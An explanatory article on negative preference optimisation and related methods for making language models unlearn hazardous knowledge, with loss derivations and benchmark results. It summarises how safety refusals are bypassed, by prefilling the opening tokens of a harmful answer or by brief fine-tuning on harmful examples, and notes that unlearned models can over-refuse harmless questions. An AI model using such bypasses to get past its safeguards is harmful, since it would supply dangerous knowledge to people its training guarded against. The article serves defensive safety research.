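# Negative preference optimisation for unlearning harmful knowledge, with training data from fine-tuned copies

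## What it means to unlearn harmful knowledge

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it has learned without retraining it from scratch. The idea began with privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their data, deleting the file doesn't undo the data's effect on a model already trained on it. In the last few years, researchers have also used the term for making a language model lose knowledge that would help someone do serious harm.

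Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a training method for unlearning harmful knowledge. It lowers the probability that a model gives to each of a set of unwanted completions, here answers to harmful requests, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before NPO training. A model with safety training refuses to write such answers, so researchers often get them from a copy of it, or a related model, that someone has fine-tuned to comply. What the method achieves is disputed, because a model can stop producing a piece of knowledge while its weights still hold it. The matter is pressing because Anthropic judged, in the June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons.

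### Completions, probabilities and training data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole completion $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts; $T$ is the length of the completion in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in it before token $t$. Products like this shrink fast. If a model gives each token of a hundred-token answer a probability of 0.9, the answer as a whole gets about 1 in 38,000, although it is just the sort of thing the model would write. For that reason researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and they often report perplexity, which corrects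 for length:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. The answer above has a perplexity of 1.11. A perplexity of 10,000 means the typical token is as unlikely as picking one particular candidate at random from 10,000 equally likely ones.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each step shifts the weights a little to raise the log probability of those examples. NPO also shifts the weights in small steps, but to lower the log probability of chosen examples.

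Those examples form the forget set, the texts or question-answer pairs that the model should lose. Nearly every method also uses a retain set of ordinary data to preserve the model's other abilities. The contents of both sets vary considerably. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used biology papers and passages from GitHub as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still follows that approach. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, wanted a model that gives no harmful answers in conversation, so their forget set was 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer to forget and a refusal to replace it. Their retain set was 1,000 ordinary conversations. They warn that without it, the model may start rejecting harmless questions too.

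The choice of retain and forget texts affects how well unlearning works. Li and colleagues first collected retain texts close to the hazardous subjects, but found that their method worked better with unrelated text, which did not reteach the forgotten material. However, the model then lost some introductory knowledge of virology and computer security along with the hazardous knowledge. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models reciting songs and books, and found that picking the forget set by plain text matching often gave weak suppression.

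### Why refusal leaves the answer in place

Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this isn't enough for unlearning because refusal training doesn't directly target the harmful answer. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes refusal-based methods, which raise the probability of a refusal given the question, from suppression-based methods, which lower the probability of the unwanted text itself. Refusal training lowers the harmful answer's probability only because the probabilities of all completions must add up to one, and the easiest place to make room for a refusal is the first token.

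There is good evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested several small open models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, to begin with a refusal phrase reduced its harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. So a model needs to learn little more than how to open with a refusal to look safe. The predictions of the safety-trained and base models along harmful answers also differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

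An attacker can get past the block in two ways. One is to write the first few tokens of the harmful answer. The share of harmful continuations rises from near zero to over 50% as the attacker supplies more tokens. The other, which works better still, is to fine-tune the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with their answers, and the share of harmful replies went from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. At 64 examples a step, that is only 384 examples, counting repeats. This is very little training to teach a subject, so the answers were more likely in the model already.

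Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, to refuse their 100 requests, and then measured how unlikely harmful answers to them were under the model. The perplexity was 1.80 without the refusal examples and 1.82 with them. On requests that the model had not seen in training, the figures were 1.71 and 1.74. Blocking only the opening of an answer would hardly change its perplexity. If training cuts the probability of the first token in the earlier hundred-token answer from 0.9 to one in a million, the model will almost never begin that way, yet the answer's perplexity rises only from 1.11 to 1.27. Perplexity is therefore a poor measure of whether a model refuses, though it is useful for checking whether the body of the answer has become unlikely.

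These results are from 2024, and training methods have changed since. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three newer open models of eight or nine billion parameters. No method met all three of their goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. The results do not rule out a method that avoids the fragility while falling short on another goal, but they hardly suggest that refusal has become a deep property of such models.

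### Facts, and the readiness to answer

Papers on this subject use "harmful knowledge" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One kind of harmful knowledge is factual, such as how a pathogen spreads or which technique gets an intruder into a network. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures this with roughly 4,000 four-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues left out the most dangerous material and asked instead about knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related. They read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, since it may have the facts but be unable to put them together in the right order.

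The other is a readiness to compose a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues are explicit that they mean harmful knowledge in this broad sense, as whatever goes into a harmful response, and their examples are the steps to make a bomb and a racist joke. The joke needs no secret fact. HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built, is the usual test here: 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only, ranging from chemical weapons to harassment and misinformation. The score is the attack success rate, the share of requests, usually disguised or reworded, that draw a harmful answer:

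$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),\,b\big)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ attempts to elicit the behaviour $b$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply carries out the behaviour and 0 if not. The number is touchier than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring methods the length of reply that the tester allows could change it by up to 30%, which makes many comparisons between papers worthless. They fixed the length at 512 tokens.

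A model could stop producing harmful outputs without losing harmful knowledge, or the reverse. A model that no longer writes out a synthesis route might still pick the right reagent in a four-option multiple-choice question, and a model with no knowledge of virology can still draft a threatening letter. A fall in attack success rate is therefore no evidence about whether the model still knows the kind of facts WMDP tests, and a fall in WMDP accuracy is no evidence about attack success rate.

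Even within the factual sense, somebody has to decide which knowledge counts as harmful. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model unlearning bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. They call this a matter of policy, and no dataset settles it. In practice, Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

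### Untraining and unlearning

Even when the boundary is clear and the forget set is ready, it is ambiguous what the model should end up like. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has been mixing up two goals. Let $D$ be all the training data and $S$ the forget set. Untraining aims at the model that training on $D$ without $S$ would have produced, so it undoes the effect of those particular examples. Unlearning aims at the model that training on $D$ without $S^{\text{full}}$ would have produced, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is every example of the behaviour or body of knowledge of which $S$ is only a sample.

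Their example is a dataset of shapes from which someone wants to delete two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it learned about circles from the others, but it may fail on the star because stars were rare. After perfect unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars. Untraining can therefore succeed by leaving the model unchanged, if the deleted examples never made much difference.

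A user who wants their records deleted is asking for untraining, but removing dangerous knowledge is, as Triantafillou and colleagues say, an unlearning problem. The case of answers written by a fine-tuned copy shows the difference. The original model never trained on those answers, so perfectly untraining them would leave it unchanged, with its hazardous knowledge intact. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set may lie outside the training data and suggest widening their definition to allow it.

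The definition is also hard to apply to a model's readiness to compose a harmful answer. One can at least imagine which documents would make up $S^{\text{full}}$ for facts about a pathogen. It is much less clear which documents would make it up for readiness to answer, since a model draws on its general ability to follow instructions whenever it complies with a request. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude very general capabilities from their definition for this sort of reason, and readiness to answer may be closer to such a capability than they allow.

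Researchers have not agreed on the vocabulary. Yoon and colleagues want to keep "unlearning" for the deletion of specified data and use other words for everything else. They classify NPO as a way of suppressing outputs. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by intention and place NPO among those meant to remove knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open which of their two goals NPO serves, and cite a finding that a model trained with it may stop producing an exact sentence but still produce a paraphrase. Sorting by intention cannot settle whether NPO removes knowledge or only suppresses outputs, because that depends on the state in which it leaves the model.

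### Three levels of forgetting

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to mid-2026, describes three such states. A determined tester would find something different in each.

| Level | What the weights still hold | What a tester would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | The knowledge, largely intact | Ordinary questions fail, but disguised prompts or other ways of sampling bring the answers back |
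| Weakening in the internal representations | A fainter version of the knowledge | Attacks recover part of it, or need more effort and more access to the model |
| True forgetting | Nothing that comes from the removed data | No attack, even with full access to the weights, gets more than it would from a model that never had the data |

The middle level is a matter of degree. The first and last are easier to tell apart, but most published measurements cannot distinguish even those two. Overlap with a reference answer, the probability of the forgotten text and its perplexity all describe outputs under prompts that the tester chose in advance, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that such figures establish only behavioural suppression. Even a perplexity in the millions concerns only one wording of one answer. To establish more, a tester has to attack the model, read its internal activations,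 or run a relearning test, which trains the model a little more and checks whether the lost material returns. The survey concludes that none of the methods it reviews achieves true forgetting by that standard. Shankar and colleagues count only true forgetting as a real defence where the knowledge is hazardous.

A model that has truly forgotten something can still score above zero on questions about it. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the data may still answer some questions partly right, using its other knowledge. Similarly, a model that has forgotten the material tested by WMDP should score no lower than about 25%, the result expected from random guessing. A model that scored well below that would be avoiding the correct option, which it could only do if it still had some way to distinguish that option from the others.

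A model retrained without the harmful data is the cleanest standard for comparison, but almost nobody can afford to retrain a large language model. A more practical test is to measure how much data and training it takes to recover the knowledge. If the weights no longer hold it, recovery should take about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. If recovery takes much less, the knowledge was only suppressed. The test can prove suppression but not removal, because a failed attempt at recovery shows only that this particular attack did not work.

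## How the negative preference loss lowers the probability of a completion

Each step of training lowers a number called the loss. In ordinary training the loss is the negative log probability of the text that the model should learn, so lowering it makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent, the older unlearning method, turns the sign round. Its loss is the log probability of the unwanted text:

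$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set $D_f$. If a model learned these texts by gradient descent on its prediction loss, gradient ascent on the same loss should roughly undo the learning. This reasoning fits records that the model trained on better than answers written by a fine-tuned copy, but gradient ascent lowers the probability of both.

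### Why gradient ascent collapses

At each position in a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. If $y$ is the unwanted token, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y}=1-p_y,\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k}=-p_k\quad(k\neq y)$$

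A step of gradient ascent pushes down the unwanted token's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. This factor is 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 and 0.99 when it is 0.01, and it stays close to 1 as further training lowers the probability. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, so its push weakens as the right token's probability approaches 1. The loss for gradient ascent also has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely.

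A language model uses the same weights for all text, so updates that continue after an answer has been forgotten keep changing weights that ordinary sentences need. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), who introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization* (and are a different group from the one behind *From Theft to Bomb-Making*), call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. When they used gradient ascent to make the model forget 1% of the authors, it came closest to a model retrained without them at the sixth step, then rapidly got worse. Its general ability also declined, and its output became repeated words and gibberish. This fails even as forgetting, because a model that had never seen these authors would still answer in sentences.

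Stopping training just before the collapse is hard to time, because Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case with no pattern they could use. Adding retain data didn't solve the problem either. In a small synthetic test with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, gradient ascent with a retain loss still drifted ever further from the retrained model on the examples to keep, while NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off.

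### From pairs of answers to a single bad one

NPO comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on people's choices between two answers. For each prompt $x$ there is a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"), and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

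where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss responds to a change in the ratios. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, with both measured against where they stood in the reference model.

Unlearning supplies only the rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore deleted the term for the preferred one and doubled the factor in front:

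$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This looks simpler with $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the completion's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Since $-\log\sigma(-u)=\log(1+e^{u})$, the loss for one answer is

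$$\ell(r)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

Because $r^\beta$ is always positive, the loss can approach zero but never fall below it. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the loss would be $2\log r$, which is the gradient ascent loss apart from a scale factor and a constant.

To see its effect on training, differentiate. The reference model is frozen, so any change in $\log r$ is a change in $\log\pi_\theta$, and

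$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

Gradient ascent has the same gradient with $W=1$ throughout. NPO is thus gradient ascent in which each answer in the forget set has its own weight, which shrinks as the model's probability of that answer falls relative to the reference's. The factor of 2 in $W$ makes it exactly 1 at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. The figures below use $\beta=0.1$, the value in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

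| Ratio $r$ | Weight $W$ | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 13.9 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 5.5 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.02 | 0.2 |

A hundred-token answer becomes a hundred thousand times less likely ($r=10^{-5}$) if each token loses only 11% of its probability. The model can still readily produce the answer at that point, so it is reasonable that the loss still pushes its probability down almost half as hard as it did at the start.

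The constant $\beta$ determines how far $r$ must fall before the weight $W$ substantially shrinks the gradient. The weight drops to one half at $r=3^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 1 in 59,000 for $\beta=0.1$, 1 in 243 for $\beta=0.2$ and 1 in 3 for $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any $r$, so $W$ does too. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this limit NPO's gradient becomes that of gradient ascent, and its loss becomes the gradient ascent loss up to a constant.

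In practice the choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal, because a value that weakens the updates too early can damage a model without making it forget. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists runs that used NPO to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Harry Potter books, from a small set of questions and answers. The model's score on questions about the books was 40.6 beforehand. With the learning rate and the number of passes through the data fixed, it ended at 10.6 with $\beta=0.05$, 14.7 with $\beta=0.1$ and 41.4 with $\beta=0.2$. The run with $\beta=0.2$ therefore produced no forgetting, yet the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 82.4 to 55.2.

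### How far the weights drift

Suppose that each training step lowers $\log r$ by an amount proportional to $W$. Gradient ascent then takes twice as many steps to reach $r=10^{-20}$ as to reach $r=10^{-10}$. With NPO at $\beta=0.1$, reaching $10^{-20}$ takes about nine times as many steps as reaching $10^{-10}$, and reaching $10^{-30}$ takes nearly ten times as many as reaching $10^{-20}$. $\log r$ falls in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but eventually only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

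Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for the weights. Their setting is logistic regression, a yes-or-no classifier with one weight for each feature of the input. There are $n$ examples to forget, no more than there are features, and they are nearly orthogonal, which means that no two of them overlap by more than a small constant divided by $n$. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the distance of the weights from their starting point grows like

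$$\text{gradient ascent: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{c\,\eta t}{n}\Big)$$

up to constants that depend on the size of the inputs, the starting weights and, for NPO, $\beta$.

The theorem's setting differs greatly from that of a language model. It assumes that examples are nearly orthogonal, so lowering the probability of one barely affects the others, and each example's updates shrink as its own probability falls. Harmful answers share grammar, much of their vocabulary and often their opening words, both with each other and with harmless answers, so lowering the probability of one will affect the others. The theorem also contains no retain set, and it measures distance only along directions in which the forget examples lie, so it doesn't bound the loss of any other ability. Even in this favourable setting, NPO only slows the drift, which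 still grows logarithmically without limit.

The case for language models therefore rests on experiments. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues tracked how far each unlearned model's predictions moved from those of the original model. The gap grew rapidly under gradient ascent, while under NPO it grew slowly and settled at a moderate level after several passes through the data. In *Simplicity Prevails*, which shares several authors with the original NPO paper, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that the weights are slow to limit the updates. Training begins at the reference model, where $W=1$ for every answer, and most of the weights were still close to 1 in the first pass through the data. NPO therefore starts out much like gradient ascent, and it can do harm before the weights fall enough to restrain it.

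### Long answers and the reference model

The weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, so it is very sensitive to length. If training halves the probability of every token, a 10-token answer has $r=2^{-10}$, and with $\beta=0.1$ its weight is still about 0.67. A 200-token answer has $r=2^{-200}$ and a weight of about $2\times10^{-6}$. NPO has then effectively stopped suppressing the long answer but is still strongly suppressing the short one, even though the tokens in both have been suppressed equally.

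This should matter for harmful answers, which are often long. HarmBench scores replies of 512 tokens. If training lowered the probability of every token in such a reply by 10%, the weight would fall below 0.01. A token whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.81 is still the most likely next token, so the loss could be near its minimum while the model would still write the answer almost word for word. In real training, the answers share model parameters, so training on some will lower the probability of others well past that point, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

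Fan and colleagues found a different pattern on TOFU, where NPO came closer to the retrained model on the longer half of the answers than on the shorter half. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier pattern, because every answer starts with $W=1$ and a long answer's gradient sums over more tokens, so it is larger early in training and shrinks sooner. Fan and colleagues instead argue that NPO distributes its updates without regard to how hard each answer is to forget, and that the short answers were harder to forget.

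They attribute the problem to the reference model. Because $r$ is a ratio, it measures how far an answer's probability has fallen but not how likely the answer was to begin with. If the original model would never have written a text, NPO still starts by pushing against it at full strength. To test this, they trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences of numbered states, with one group to keep and one to forget, and left out a second group that was also in the forget set. NPO lowered the probability of the unseen group faster than their own method did, and it was worse at making the model forget the group it had been trained to produce. NPO could waste effort in the same way on harmful answers from another model, if the target model already gives their wording a low probability.

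Their remedy, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the number of tokens $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant $\gamma$ can demand a stricter level of forgetting, but Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero because larger values cost more general ability. The weight then becomes

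$$W'=\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/T}}{1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/T}}=\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{2}{1+\mathrm{PPL}^{\beta}}$$

where the second form follows from the definition of perplexity. SimNPO's brake thus responds to how unlikely the answer is per token under the current model. With $\beta=1$, an answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of $0.95/T$, and when they fall to 0.45 it gets $0.62/T$. That holds for 10 tokens or 200. The factor $1/T$ also stops long answers from dominating the early steps.

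SimNPO beat NPO on TOFU, but the results on hazardous knowledge are mixed. In Fan and colleagues' own test on WMDP, SimNPO did about as well as NPO, and both did worse than representation misdirection (RMU). RMU, the method published with that benchmark, pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random values. Yang and colleagues got a very different result on Zephyr-7B, training on passages of up to 512 tokens. NPO lowered the score on the biology questions only from 63.7% to 62.7%. SimNPO lowered it to 27.1%, close to guessing, but the score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, dropped from 58.1% to 47.4%. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, report that NPO cut the biology score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 64.1% to 34.7%, with MMLU down by only three points. The length of the passages may therefore not fully explain NPO's failure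 on Zephyr-7B, as the arithmetic would suggest. The model, the retain loss and the settings all differ between these papers, and together they evidently matter at least as much as the choice between NPO and SimNPO.

### Weighting single tokens

SimNPO still gives every token in an answer the same weight $W$, so the word "the" counts as much as the name of a pathogen, though the model should forget only the name. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 set the weight token by token.

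CALIBURN, which first appeared under the name CATNIP, replaces the frozen reference model with a figure that comes from the model in training. Write $p_t$ for the probability of the answer's $t$-th token given everything before it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CALIBURN}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\left(1-\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_t}{1-\hat p_t}\Big)\right)\right]$$

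where $\hat p_t$ is the same number as $p_t$, except that the training procedure treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. The fraction is the odds of the token against all other tokens together. Each token's gradient ascent push is then multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{\beta\,p_t^{\beta}}{p_t^{\beta}+(1-p_t)^{\beta}}$$

as well as by $1/T$. With $\beta=2$, one of the settings that Yang and colleagues recommend, $w_t$ is 1.98 for a token with a probability of 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.1.

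Yang and colleagues describe this as penalising the model's most confident tokens most strongly, which is true of the weight but not of the total push. The total push is the weight multiplied by the gradient ascent push, which contains the factor $1-p_t$ from earlier and is therefore small for confident tokens. The resulting push on the token's own logit is about 0.20 at a probability of 0.9, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.1, compared with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 under plain gradient ascent. The main gain is that CALIBURN barely pushes down tokens that have already become unlikely.

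Yang and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing it, using the small set of Harry Potter questions. The full method lowered the score on the books from 40.0 to 0.7. Using a fixed reference model in place of the odds lowered it to 21.2, and using one weight for the whole answer lowered it only to 35.0. Working by token seems to have mattered more than removing the reference model. The full method also did better than the earlier methods on hazardous biology, where it cut the WMDP score to 28.4% and left MMLU at 51.4% without using any retain data. RMU with retain data removed slightly less of the hazardous knowledge (31.9% on WMDP) but preserved almost all of the model's general ability (57.2% on MMLU). On TOFU, however, the simpler weighted gradient ascent, which scales each token's gradient by the model's confidence in that token, did as well or better on most measures.

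Yang and colleagues sorted tokens by hand into those specific to Harry Potter and those with only a grammatical function, and compared their probabilities before and after unlearning. Under CALIBURN, all fourteen Harry Potter tokens became less likely, by between 16% and 96%, while most of the grammatical tokens lost under 17%. NPO's effects were erratic. It reduced the probability of a token from "Voldemort" almost to zero, but "Snape" lost less than 1% and "Harry" about 3%, while "the" lost 38% and "a" lost 53%. This is probably because NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, so differences in the push on each token come largely from $1-p_t$, which is small for tokens the model was nearly certain of, such as "Snape" and "Harry", and much larger for "the" and "a". The sample is small, hand-labelled and from one task, but it is consistent with the view that NPO can make an answer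 improbable by disturbing the words around a fact while leaving the fact in place.

Other methods try to find the important tokens directly. Wu and Zhou hide the nouns in the question and measure how much the log probability of each answer token shifts. A large shift suggests that the token depends on the knowledge being unlearned. Each token's score combines this shift with a smaller contribution from the model's uncertainty at that token. They then either apply the unlearning loss only to the top 20% of tokens or weight all tokens smoothly by their scores. On WMDP, the top-20% version improved NPO's forgetting slightly and its retention of other knowledge more. With Qwen-3-8B, the biology score fell from 42.6% to 40.8%, and MMLU rose from 57.1% to 61.6%.

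Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, sort the words of each answer into unwanted and general ones. They either ask ChatGPT or mask each word in turn and have a small language model guess it, on the theory that a guessable word reveals nothing secret. When they restricted NPO to the unwanted words, the loss on the general words still rose, and general ability on TOFU still fell by 74%. The decline slowed markedly only when they trained the model to keep the general words at the same time.

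Choosing tokens makes good sense for a name or a birthplace. It is less clear how this would work for instructions, where each word may be harmless and the danger lies in combining them in a particular order. An update that concentrates on a fifth of the tokens may also leave the rest of the answer intact, so the knowledge may be hidden rather than removed. Wu and Zhou acknowledge this risk, but they did not test whether a little further training brings the knowledge back.

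### Where the lost probability goes

Whatever probability the unwanted token loses, other tokens must gain. DPO settles the matter by including a preferred answer. NPO deleted it.

The derivatives at the start of this section show that a gradient ascent step lowers the unwanted logit and raises every other logit $z_k$ in proportion to $p_k$, so the likeliest alternatives gain most. Suppose the unwanted token has a probability of 0.6, a single alternative has 0.3, and a hundred unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.1. One step of size 1 on the logits lowers the unwanted token's probability to 0.44 and raises the alternative's to 0.45, while the unrelated tokens' combined probability rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. The alternative is now the most likely token. If it is a synonym, the model will give the same answer in slightly different words.

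*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2025) reports this in real models and calls it the probability seesaw effect. The paper compares the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, where several tokens had a fair share of the probability, the second most likely token first became the top one, and it could be just as sensitive. Further suppression then spread the probability over random tokens. Gemma-2-2B had put nearly all its probability on one token, so no other token was likely enough to replace it, and the probability spread over random tokens immediately. The loss on a single answer pushes down only that answer's tokens, so it doesn't explain this spread. The spread most likely arises because the forget set contains many overlapping answers that all affect the same weights.

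Unlearning can make a model's answers much less fluent. When asked for a person's mailing address, the unlearned models repeated "at". Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the fluency of answers about the forgotten material from 1 to 5. The NPO model scored 1.12, compared with 4.90 for the original model, even though they had trained the NPO model with a retain loss. A closely related NPO model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, fell only from 45.2% to 44.3%, so checking that score alone would not reveal the problem.

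*What a retain loss changes.* The usual combination is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

where the second term is either the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's predictions there have moved from the original's. It contains no answer to the forgotten questions, but it preserves the habits of writing that any answer needs. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that it also brought the model closer to the retrained one on the forget set, as they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 2. Beyond that, forgetting got worse again. Their guess is that the retain term protects sentence patterns while NPO attacks the specific facts, so that the model writes a fluent answer with the wrong details. That is what they saw on TOFU, and it is hard to square with the repeated "at".

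The kind of retain loss may account for part of the difference. When Xu and colleagues switched from the prediction loss to the measure of movement, fluency on the forgotten questions rose from 1.12 to 4.65, but the share of knowledge that counted as forgotten fell from 99% to 82%. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the Harry Potter books. Adding the same kind of retain term to NPO recovered almost all of the lost MMLU score, but the score on the books fell only from 40.0 to 33.6, compared with 25.2 without the term.

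*What a replacement answer changes.* The more direct course is to tell the model what to write by adding a term that raises the probability of a chosen reply $\tilde y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{replace}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

When the model is trained to reply "I don't know", probability moves from the original completion to that reply, and the output stays readable. But Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way, or with DPO, began to say "I don't know" to common-sense questions as well. Instead of a stock phrase, ReLearn uses a language model to reword each question in four ways and write vague but relevant answers. It checks these for leaks, then trains on them in the ordinary way, without a loss term that lowers the probability of a completion. Human raters scored ReLearn's replies 4.72 out of 5 for relevance and 4.30 for forgetting,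 compared with 1.22 and 4.82 for NPO.

Like refusal training, training on replacement answers alone mainly changes the first few tokens and does little about the rest of the old answer. NPO acts on the whole answer but doesn't teach the model what to output instead. For harmful requests, it therefore makes sense to use both, together with a retain loss, and *From Theft to Bomb-Making* provides the data for all three.

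## Comparison with a model retrained without the data

The strictest test of unlearning is whether the unlearned model behaves like a model trained from the same starting point on all the data except the forget set. This test detects both too little forgetting and too much, such as when the unlearned model answers in gibberish.

The comparison is cleanest with facts that the model could have learned from only one place. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made up such facts for *TOFU*. They gave GPT-4 a birthplace, a birth year, a genre and similar details for each of 200 fictitious authors, and had it write 20 question-answer pairs about each. The original model is a language model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs, and the retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the pairs about the authors to keep. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

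### How forget quality works

Comparing what the two models write is awkward, because one fact has many wordings and a model may simply have learned to decline. Maini and colleagues instead measure how probable each model finds answers that GPT-4 wrote in advance. For each question $q$ there is a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ with the same sentence pattern. The truth ratio is

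$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

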